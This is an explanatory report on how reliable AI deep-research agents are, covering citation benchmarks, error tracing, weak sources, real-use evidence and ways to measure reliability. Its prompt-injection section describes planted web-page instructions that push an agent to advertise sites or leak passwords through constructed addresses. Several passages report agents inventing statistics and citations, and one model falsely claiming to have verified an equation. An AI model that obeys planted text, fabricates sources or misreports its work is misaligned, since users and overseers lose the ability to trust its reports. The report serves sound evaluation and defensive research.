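Neither formula counts uncited claims. An agent can also raise its number of effective citations by citing several pages for the same fact, even if the extra pages add little for the reader. According to *A Tale of Two Graphs*, the successor to DeepResearch Bench replaced FACT with a measure of whether the report includes the relevant facts.

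Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compared every statement in a report with every source it listed. They put 303 questions to commercial products through their public websites. More than half were debate questions, some with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Their software filled in two tables for each answer. In the first, C_ij is 1 if statement i cites source j. In the second, F_ij is 1 if source j supports statement i, whether or not the statement cites it. Then

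citation accuracy = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ C_ij

citation thoroughness = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ F_ij

If three listed sources support a statement and the report cites only one of them, accuracy is 100% and thoroughness is 33%. The second table also shows which statements have no support in any listed source.

| | FACT accuracy | Effective citations | DeepTRACE accuracy | Supported by no listed source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
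| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 111.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 | | |
| YouChat | | | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | | | 62.1% | 90.2% |

Perplexity had the highest accuracy on FACT (June 2025) and the second lowest on DeepTRACE (August 2025). The products and questions differed, but such a large gap suggests that the methods differed too. DeepTRACE counts only 12.4% of Gemini's statements as relevant to the question, which is hard to believe of a product that was winning other comparisons. This affects the last column, which covers only relevant statements. The text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the table does. The judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). The reported 97.5% is therefore weak evidence that almost nothing in Perplexity's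 reports was supported.

A report can be one-sided even if all its citations are accurate. Under DeepTRACE's simpler test of balance, an answer to a debate question is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. By this undemanding standard, OpenAI's system gave one-sided answers to 55% of the debate questions and Copilot to 95%.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

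In a newer test from 2026, Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models in their own harness instead of testing the commercial products. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to pages on the right topic could easily think the report is better sourced than it is.

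They also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 38.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 61.2% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. That is plausible, but a model that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The rule for end-of-passage citations could also exaggerate the decline if longer research leads to longer passages. The decline is compatible with the gains from extra searching on BrowseComp, where the agent needs only one right answer and nobody checks the other things it read. Both models are several versions old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

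### Tracing an error to its origin

A low score doesn't show a developer which part of the system to fix. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three systems on DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard in May 2026. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes one chapter at a time.

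The tracing begins with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but has none that supports it. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, compares the sentence with everything the last agent received. For example, the sentence might be "At −10 °C the buses cover 240 km". If nothing in the agent's inputs supports it, the agent hallucinated. If a researcher's note contains the figure but gives no source, the fault is reliance on uncited input. If the note gives a source but the agent leaves it out, the fault is uncited output. If a sentence compares two trials but cites only one, the fault is insufficient citations. When the judge finds no fault, the software goes back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage and repeats the test, until it finds a fault or reaches the original web page.

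Hirsch and colleagues also sampled up to 200 sentences or extracts from each kind of agent, over 20 tasks, including material that never reached a report. The table gives the share with a mistake:

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Planner | 22.0% | | |
| Reporter | | 61.6% | |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
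| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | |

In the final reports, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% of those in MS-Agent's were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent had material that supported the sentence but did not link it to a proper source. MS-Agent, for example, sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the web page behind them.

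In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that didn't contain them. The system's RACE score was still competitive with MS-Agent's, which shows that a grade for report quality can reveal little about citations. TrajectoryKit used a small open model throughout, while the other two systems used stronger models for their orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they didn't test it by swapping the models.

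The tracing attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to its orchestrator and only 14.8% to its researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that much of the researcher's work never reaches the report. Another is that the tracing works backwards and stops at the first fault, so when both agents have made a mistake, it attributes the error to the orchestrator. The method's error labels also matched those of human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

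The diagnosis led to two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts copied from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, each change raised citation recall from about 64.5% to 70% without noticeably affecting the RACE score. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

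### When the source itself is weak

An agent can cite a page faithfully and still mislead the reader if the page is unreliable. Seo and colleagues asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The models were chatbots rather than deep-research systems, but they searched the same web. Of their 761,495 citations, 29% led to blogs or social media and 21% to company pages, but only 17.5% to official institutions and 9% to research.

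Whether a source is suitable depends on the question, since a personal blog may be fine for a recipe but not for a drug dose. Seo and colleagues judged 27.1% of the citations they examined unsuitable for their subject and found that 30.6% misrepresented the cited page. The two faults often occurred in different models. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8% of the time and misrepresented 42% of its sources, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30% of the time and misrepresented 12%. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers contained at least one faulty citation, counting sources whose purpose didn't fit the question as faults.

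The wording of an answer may not show whether its sources are sound. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. Models from the same company tended to use similar kinds of source, so the search engine behind a model probably affects the choice of sources more than the model does.

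Businesses have a reason to write pages that AI systems will cite, but the evidence that they can do so reliably is mixed. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) describes one study in which adding statistics and quotations gave a page a larger part in the answer, but only if the system had already retrieved it. Another study found that most such rewriting was ineffective and often hurt a page's ranking, and a survey of 45 studies found no technique with a stable effect across platforms. A company doesn't need these techniques if its page, such as a bus manufacturer's brochure, is already the first result.

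*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a test called DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence that they encountered early or often, so ten websites that copied one mistaken figure could look like ten confirmations. Pages where anyone can post or edit text add to the risk. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that such pages accounted for 17% to 23% of the addresses retrieved by three open agents, and 12.1% of citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research. For many subjects, agents return to the same few pages, so one false statement could affect many reports.

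A cited page can also be out of date. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded 3,996 sources from 12 search and AI systems on eight qualities, including freshness and authority. GPT-5's sources scored highest overall. One of the researchers works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. Freshness was the hardest quality to grade automatically, with an average error of 0.91 on a five-point scale, nearly twice that of most others. The date on a page may only show when someone last changed its layout. Retracted papers pose a similar problem. A journal normally marks a paper it has withdrawn, but a copy on another site may have no notice. An agent that reads the copy can summarise it accurately and pass every citation check.

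Some of the best sources are hard for software to read. When Rao and colleagues checked citations on academic questions, 6.6% to 17% of the cited links blocked their software, depending on the model. Most belonged to academic publishers, and nearly all of these pages opened in a real browser. An agent blocked in the same way may have to rely on an abstract or another site's summary.

### Prompt injection

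In a prompt injection, text planted in a web page may tell the agent to recommend a certain product or to send the user's private data to a stranger. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of web pages as one stream of text, so it can mistake text on a page for the user's instructions. A deep-research system is especially vulnerable because it may read hundreds of pages that neither the user nor the developer has seen.

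OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports tests of five attacks, including ones that tried to make the system advertise a website or give a random location as its answer. OpenAI ran each attack about 200 times in text and about 30 times with images:

| Attack success rate | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.5% to 4.0% | 0% to 0.5% |
| With images | 5.4% to 18.5% | 0% to 2.6% |

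OpenAI achieved the reduction with additional training. It also prevented the system from constructing web addresses, because an attacker could otherwise steal a password by having the agent put it into an address and open that address. The image tests were small. With no successes in 32 attempts, for example, the true success rate could still be about 9%. OpenAI expected real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

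Current models resist prompt injection much better than earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. OpenAI generated the tests with an automated attacker named GPT-Red and had used the same approach in training, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 tries succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

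These defences teach a model to ignore instructions in web pages, so they do not protect against a page that makes false claims but contains no instructions.

### Remedies and what they cost

Dead and invented links are the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address, and the share of broken links fell below 1% (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). A much smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, usually because a site blocked it. Even a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

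In February 2026, OpenAI added an option to restrict searches to chosen sites. The official could limit the agent to ministries, transport agencies and journals, which would exclude weak sources such as brochures and forums and leave fewer places for an attacker to plant text. But the best winter trial might be on the website of a small bus operator that the official has never heard of. Restricting the search gives up much of the agent's ability to find "niche, non-intuitive information", which OpenAI had advertised as a particular strength of deep research. It also doesn't stop the agent from misreading the sources it finds. In the study by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5 had the most suitable sources and still misrepresented more than two fifths of them.

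*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that agents link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, instead of to a whole page. The system has to do more work, and someone still has to read the evidence, but reading a passage is much faster than searching a 60-page PDF. In the invented bus report, a link to the exact row of the operator's table would have shown the words "diesel-burning heater" beside the 240 km figure.

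## What has been found when people use them for real work?

People who use a deep-research system for their own work rarely know the right answer beforehand, and few check every citation. Evidence from real use is therefore scarcer than evidence from benchmarks, and little of it concerns deep-research products alone.

### FutureSearch's six requests

A tester can get round the first problem by asking about something they have already researched. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI tools for forecasting and research, did this with OpenAI's system in the month of its launch. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) describes six requests for which the company knew the right answers:

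| Request | OpenAI's system | FutureSearch's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score by an agent on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark | 17.5% | 34.5% |
| UK excess deaths per million by the end of 2023 | 2,730 | 3,473 |
| Original source of a widely quoted forecast of cybercrime costs | Statista | Cybersecurity Ventures |
| World market for alternative meat in 2023 | $7.2 billion | $6.4 billion |
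| Check Point Software's products and the attacks they relate to | 34 products, with 118 of 170 cells correct | 45 products |
| OpenAI's current projects | mixed confirmed projects with speculation and missed some public ones | no single answer |

In one of these cases, the system opened the original Cybersecurity Ventures document but still credited Statista. In another, it reported reading the Good Food Institute's study of alternative meat but took the figure from a weaker source.

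On Cybench, the system used a figure that several sources agreed on rather than the most recent one. That is reasonable for settled facts but not for records, because a new record may appear on only one page while dozens still give the old one. For excess deaths, it extrapolated from old data and looked for confirmation on Reddit instead of using the full dataset from Our World in Data.

The Check Point table would probably have been the hardest for a customer to correct. The system filled in five cells for each of 34 products and got 69% of the cells right. A complete table would have had 225 cells, so the system supplied only about 52% of the correct information. A reader could find the wrong cells by checking each one, but nothing in the table showed that eleven products were missing. FutureSearch calls this "misinformation by omission" and considers it particularly dangerous because the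 result looks complete.

The company's other main complaint was overconfidence, since the system often gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted uncertainty. A user given the figure of 2,730 deaths per million, for example, would have had little reason to suspect that it was 21% too low. OpenAI had acknowledged at launch that the system was poorly calibrated.

FutureSearch presented the six cases as "strange failures", so they don't show how often the system failed. Some of the answers FutureSearch treated as correct are also debatable. The size of a market depends on what one includes, and excess deaths depend on an estimate of how many people would have died anyway. The misattributed forecast and the missing products are clearer mistakes.

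FutureSearch judged the system better than some of its competitors but significantly worse than intelligent people doing the same research. It gave no scores for the people, so the size of that gap is unknown. It recommended the system for combining information when completeness isn't critical, and thought it might suit niche, qualitative questions. It advised against using it for an introduction to an unfamiliar topic, because a newcomer, like the official who knows little about electric buses, can't tell what the report leaves out.

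In an October 2025 update, FutureSearch reported that OpenAI's Deep Research had done worse than o3 with ordinary search in ChatGPT. The result came from FutureSearch's own later benchmark, Deep Research Bench, which is separate from the similarly named test by Du and colleagues. A product made for long research therefore had no lasting advantage over a newer chatbot with a search tool. OpenAI has since replaced the model FutureSearch tested.

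### Errors in ordinary ChatGPT requests

OpenAI can draw on far more real requests than an outside tester can. For its GPT-5 system card, it collected prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had several models answer them with browsing on. A language model with web access then listed the factual claims in each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI published these results in August 2025:

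| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-main (the faster version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5-thinking made about a third as many errors per claim as o3, and less than a quarter as many of its answers contained a major error. Its answers contained almost as many correct claims as o3's, so it didn't reduce errors by saying much less.

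The o3 figures are especially relevant because OpenAI built the first version of Deep Research on o3. But they come from ordinary conversations, where o3's answers contained about nine claims each. Deep Research had extra training in browsing, spent much longer on each request and wrote much more. OpenAI's research reports averaged 127 statements in *ReportBench*. A report of that length would contain about 16 errors at o3's error rate and about six at GPT-5-thinking's. The true numbers could be lower because the system reads more before it answers, or higher because a long report has to combine more material.

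To check the grader, OpenAI had people assess the claims independently. They agreed with it on whether a claim was factual 75% of the time, which is low for measuring a 4.5% error rate. If the claims were a random sample, people disagreed with the grader about five times as often as it found an error in GPT-5-thinking's answers. The card doesn't describe the sample, however, and it may have contained an unusually large share of doubtful claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed. This gives some support to comparisons between models, since the same grader marked them all, but the absolute error rates are less certain.

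OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and sorted the prompts by subject. Error rates were below 1% in five subjects. Two of these, business and marketing research and the writing and reviewing of academic essays, are close to what people ask of deep-research systems. The version of Deep Research that OpenAI introduced in February 2026 is based on GPT-5.2. Comparing these error rates with the earlier 4.5% would overstate the improvement, because they cover only selected subjects. Across all the prompts, OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as on par with earlier models or slightly better. At an error rate of 1%, a report with 127 statements would still contain about one error on average.

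### Misreported work in live traffic

The GPT-5.2 card also includes a measurement from live use. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product. Monitoring software checked the model's reasoning and answers for deception, which included inventing facts or citations, misreporting what a tool had returned, and expressing more confidence than the reasoning justified.

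By this measure, GPT-5.2 was deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI says GPT-5.2's rate was only slightly lower than GPT-5's, so GPT-5.1 must have been much worse than GPT-5, the model it replaced. Subscribers could not easily have noticed, because updates keep the same product name and people generally expect them to be better.

A deception rate measures how often a model's output misrepresents its reasoning or its work, rather than how often its answers are wrong. If an agent misreads a table and reports the wrong range for a bus, its reasoning and its answer agree, so the monitor has nothing to detect. A correct answer can still count as deceptive if it comes with a claim to have checked a source that the model never opened. Readers of research reports need both kinds of information, since a false account of the work makes it harder to decide what to check.

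For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a simulation instead. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and labelled the results automatically. It used only text conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The simulation predicted that Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often.

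OpenAI tested the simulation by using GPT-5.5 to rewrite its own replies and comparing the result with what had happened. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the simulated rate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Comparing one simulation with another should cancel out part of that error. But OpenAI used a lenient statistical test and did not correct for testing several kinds of behaviour at once, so the 10% improvement could be due to chance.

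The same card describes a case in which OpenAI staff were using Sol as a programming agent. Sol updated a draft of an internal research document to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it hadn't done the calculation. When someone challenged this, Sol found that the program had simply been given the expected result. OpenAI says such behaviour remains rare in absolute terms. The person who challenged Sol presumably knew enough to be suspicious, and a user who knew less might have accepted the claim.

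### Answers that users had flagged

OpenAI's 2026 cards give more attention to conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI gives these conversations to a new model and measures how often it makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an August update that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been the model for everyday chats. OpenAI tested the new versions on three sets of difficult prompts: conversations with many factual claims, conversations with reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. The updated Sol cut error rates by about 60% on all three sets. Luna, a smaller model, cut them by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

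GPT-6 Astra, released in September, again made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the reported conversations. OpenAI found the largest gains when the models had very little time to reason, so users who let the model think longer may notice less difference. In a separate test where the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra did. The October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has a section on user-flagged cases.

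These results point in an encouraging direction, and they concern mistakes that mattered enough for someone to report them. But users can't tell from them how many errors to expect. OpenAI warns that it chose hard prompts and that the rates don't represent ordinary use. Also, a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%.

Using complaints to measure progress also has two problems. First, OpenAI selected the conversations because earlier models had failed on them. Since errors vary from run to run, a new model that was no better overall would probably still repeat fewer of those mistakes. More importantly, people can report only the errors they notice. If the official never discovers that the 240 km range depends on a diesel heater, that conversation won't enter the test, however serious the consequences. A model could therefore improve on reported errors while making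 just as many that users miss.

All these figures from OpenAI describe ChatGPT in general. Most of the conversations they are based on were probably short, and the cards give no separate error rate for deep research.

### Doctors' own questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used 620 questions that doctors in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, in the course of their work. The study compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of the general models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The graders were 149 practising physicians from 36 US states, who each judged answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which system had written which answer.

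They preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria they assessed: accuracy, clinical usefulness, completeness, source quality, and how easily a reader could verify the answer. On the doctors' questions, its win difference (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost) ranged from 25 to 39 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that practising doctors found the specialised tool's answers better, because the questions were real, the grading was blind and the graders knew the subject. But the doctors who asked the questions had already chosen OpenEvidence, perhaps because it suits their kinds of question, and the company has had ample opportunity to improve its product on similar questions. The study also included 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's health test, which makes the comparison less dependent on OpenEvidence's own users.

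A preference for one answer also doesn't show that it is right, since one answer can win when both are safe or when both contain a dangerous mistake. A hospital therefore can't use the win differences to estimate how often OpenEvidence is wrong. Time saved isn't one of the five qualities.

The general models have also improved since. On HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models serve clinicians, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 and GPT-6 Astra 64.7, according to OpenAI. Unless OpenEvidence has improved as much, its lead may have shrunk.

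The study also compared the doctors' verdicts with those of model judges. The judges differed systematically from the doctors but generally agreed with them on which system was best. Du and colleagues had found much the same with research reports.

None of the four systems was running as a deep-research product. DR. INFO, an AI assistant for clinicians, is somewhat closer because it works as an agent. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) describes a five-day pilot with 29 physicians and medical students. They rated it positively for saving time and supporting decisions, and their ratings stayed stable throughout. Less experienced participants seemed to find it more helpful for decisions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants mainly asked for faster and more specific answers.

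The pilot's most impressive result is a net promoter score of 81.2, on a scale from −100 to 100. The score is the percentage of people who would enthusiastically recommend a product minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic. But only 16 of the 29 participants completed the final evaluation. The paper also gives a more conservative score of 44.8, which matches the result of counting the 13 missing people as neutral. If all 13 had been unenthusiastic, the score would have been zero. People who dislike a tool are more likely to stop answering questions about it, though the missing participants may just have been busy.

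Nobody checked whether DR. INFO's answers were correct, and the paper calls for such a check as a necessary next step. This also matters for the time savings, because a doctor who accepts an answer without checking it will save more time than one who follows the references, and will feel just as satisfied unless the answer turns out to be wrong. The pilot also relied on participants' own impressions of the time saved and did not measure it objectively.

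Other professionals have graded deep-research systems on work like their own, but mostly on tasks that an evaluator wrote or selected. The former consultants in the study by Asthana and colleagues rejected most of every system's responses, but the tasks contained deliberate traps. Mollick's favourable experience came from a single report on a question he had chosen and knew well. The two results are compatible, because a draft can impress an expert reader and still fall short of what a consultancy could send to a client.

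### Mistakes that became public

Some errors are found only after an organisation has published them. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. GPT-4o is a general language model, so the case is weak evidence about deep-research products.

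KPMG had a similar embarrassment in 2026, when one of its reports on AI was found to contain hallucinations. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, relayed a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it benefits from publicity about the problem, although anyone can check whether a cited work exists. A chatbot can invent a citation as easily as a research agent can, so the hallucinations alone don't show which kind of tool produced them.

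Both cases show that AI errors can get past review at a large professional firm, even though clients pay partly for that review. It is therefore risky to assume that a colleague will check the references later, including at the official's council, which is unlikely to have more reviewers than Deloitte.

But we can't calculate an error rate from public failures, because nobody knows how many reports firms have published without trouble using the same tools. One faulty report in ten would be scandalous, but one in ten thousand might compare well with reports that people write unaided. Public failures are also unrepresentative. Outsiders are more likely to examine a government contract or a large firm's report than an internal memo, and they can spot an invented reference in minutes. A real reference that doesn't support its claim takes longer to find, and a missing winter trial might never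 be noticed. A rise in the number of cases could come from worse tools, more people using them, or more people checking the references.

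## How could reliability in real use be measured?

The obvious way to measure reliability in real use is to check a random sample of the reports people have commissioned. Only the companies that run the agents can draw that sample, and even they would have trouble checking it.

### Unknown requests and missing answers

Outsiders don't know what users ask, so they can't tell whether a benchmark resembles real work, but companies can find out. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed real use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, through an automated process designed to protect users' privacy. They found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A benchmark that resembled these users' work in January would no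 longer have done so by June.

Outsiders have to find substitutes for real users' requests. For LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues hired people to write requests. A language model then discarded those that were unclear or lacked context, and removed actions such as creating files from the rest. Experts divided each request into smaller questions and added demands, such as resolving a conflict between sources. The finished tasks are clearer than ordinary requests but also more demanding, so we can't tell whether the top score of 63.4% overstates or understates reliability in real use.

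Many real questions also have no known answer. Xie and colleagues built DR³-Eval from volunteers' files but left out tasks without a single clear answer. This made the grading fairer but would have excluded the official's question, since the right bus depends partly on how much the council values clean air. Sometimes an evaluator can wait for the answer. A winter of driving would show whether the buses cover 240 km, but by then the AI company would probably have replaced the system that made the prediction.

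### Results that change between runs

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, measured how much ChatGPT's ordinary web search varies. They took 80 questions from Search Arena, a public collection of conversations with AI search systems, and asked ChatGPT each one 20 times with GPT-5.3 Instant and 20 times with GPT-5.5 Instant. Of the pages GPT-5.3 retrieved for a question, 41% came up in only one of the 20 runs, as did 45% of GPT-5.5's. Fewer than one page in ten came up in at least 14 runs.

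To compare two runs, they divided the number of pages that both retrieved by the number that either retrieved:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average was about 0.30 for both models. At that level, two runs that each retrieve 20 pages have only about nine in common. Runs agreed more often on the website than on the exact page, with an average of about 0.40 for websites. A deep-research run makes many more searches than these models did, so it probably has more chances to diverge.

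The product also changed during the study. Jiang and colleagues had planned to test two other models fully, but OpenAI retired both before they could finish. ChatGPT also switched to a fallback model in two sessions, after 14 runs in one and 16 in the other. An evaluator who didn't record which model produced each answer would have unknowingly averaged results from two different systems.

### The app and the programming interface

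Evaluators often test a model through its API, the interface other software uses to send it requests, because a program can submit thousands of questions that way, but customers mostly use the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that an app can add filters and hidden instructions that greatly change the output.

Jiang and colleagues also put the 80 questions to OpenAI's API, 20 times each, with web search on and settings close to the app's. They then counted how many of the pages and sites that ChatGPT had cited also turned up in the API's results or in the first five pages of Google results:

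| Share of ChatGPT's citations found in | Pages, GPT-5.3 | Pages, GPT-5.5 | Sites, GPT-5.3 | Sites, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results | 9.4% | 6.4% | 26.1% | 22.8% |
| the API's citations | 12.3% | 13.0% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| all the API's sources | 22.9% | 22.5% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Google and all the API's sources | 28.3% | 26.2% | 50.3% | 48.7% |

The count includes supporting pages that ChatGPT attached to a citation without displaying them separately, which makes a full match harder. Ordinary variation between runs also explains some of the mismatch. A fairer baseline would be how well the citations from 20 runs in the app predict those from another 20. Even so, anyone auditing ChatGPT's citations through the API would have examined mostly pages the app didn't cite.

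The app and the API can also draw on different kinds of sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT's app relied mainly on journalism and product reviews, while OpenAI's API drew more on manufacturers and brands. An evaluator who used the API to ask about electric buses might therefore criticize ChatGPT for relying on manufacturers' material that the app's users seldom get.

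The gap varies by company. *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of questions about mental health, found that the small model GPT-5.4-mini cited 31 sites in total through the API, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. The API model searched the web for only half of its requests. Google's API and its AI Overview feature were much closer, citing 457 and 468 sites in English.

A system's accuracy can differ between its API and its chatbot app even without web search. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks, with search turned off or, where that wasn't possible, the model told not to use it. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and their repeated runs agreed slightly more often (96.9% against 94.8%). The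 API and app rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52, and the system that ranked first through the API often didn't rank first in the app. Adding approximate copies of the apps' hidden instructions made the API about as inconsistent as the apps but didn't close the accuracy gap.

The companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model each app uses, so part of the gap could come from different models. The API score is the relevant one for a business that builds its own product on the API. But most published reliability scores come from testing something slightly different from what a subscriber uses, and they tend to overstate how reliable the subscriber's product is.

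### Unnoticed errors and private requests

In April 2026, the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper, and the summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the paper reported poetry workshops about environmental change and had nothing to do with memory. The error was noticed only because Illingworth had written the paper.

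Most users don't have that advantage, and those who notice an error don't always report it. If e is the share of reports with a serious error, d the share of those errors that users notice, and r the share of noticed errors that they report, then

complaint rate = e × d × r

With e = 10%, d = 50% and r = 20%, users complain about 1% of reports. Suppose a new version writes more persuasively, so that users notice only a quarter of the errors. The complaint rate falls to 0.5%, and a company that relied on complaints would conclude that it had halved the error rate, although the reports are no more accurate.

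Privacy makes this hard for outsiders to check. The official's request might include a manufacturer's confidential quotation and the depot's repair records, which nobody could publish in a benchmark. Xie and colleagues paid volunteers, mostly students, for their files, then removed personal and commercial details with software and a manual check. That works for willing volunteers, but the removed details may be the ones that made a task difficult. When a company evaluates private requests itself, readers have to trust its sampling and grading. Independent auditors could inspect the requests under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals, though they would still depend on the company for access.

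### Possible designs

Sampling production traffic, as OpenAI did for its GPT-5 system card, best represents what people ask. But it covers only the company's own users, and the company chooses the period, the sample and the grader. A grader who sees only the conversation also can't tell whether the report helped the person who requested it.

Users' flags and ratings take almost no effort to collect and help developers find mistakes that mattered to someone. They are better for discovering kinds of failure than for estimating how often failures occur, because users can't report errors they don't notice.

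In Search Arena, a collection built through side-by-side voting, people entered their own questions, received answers from two anonymous systems and could vote for the better one. The questions are real and neither system's developer controls the vote, but Search Arena found that people preferred answers with more citations even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. Voting would probably work even less well for long reports, because few people will read two 20-page documents and check their sources before choosing. It also only compares the systems and doesn't measure how reliable either one is.

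Experts can audit finished work more thoroughly. In OpenAI's test GDPval, graders compared AI output with professionals' work on 220 tasks, without knowing which was which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time. The models are now old, but the comparison is worth copying because human consultants make mistakes too. The main bias is that the tasks may be clearer than the jobs people actually delegate, since OpenAI and its experts prepared them for a test.

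Experts also miss things and disagree. When two or three experts applied LifeSearch's written criteria to the same reports, they initially disagreed on 65 of 402 verdicts. Two auditors working separately can at least estimate how much they have both missed. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and m errors are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / m

When one auditor lists 12 errors, the other lists 10 and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together the auditors found 16 different errors, so about four remain. The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. A missing winter trial is hard for anyone to spot, so the true total is probably higher.

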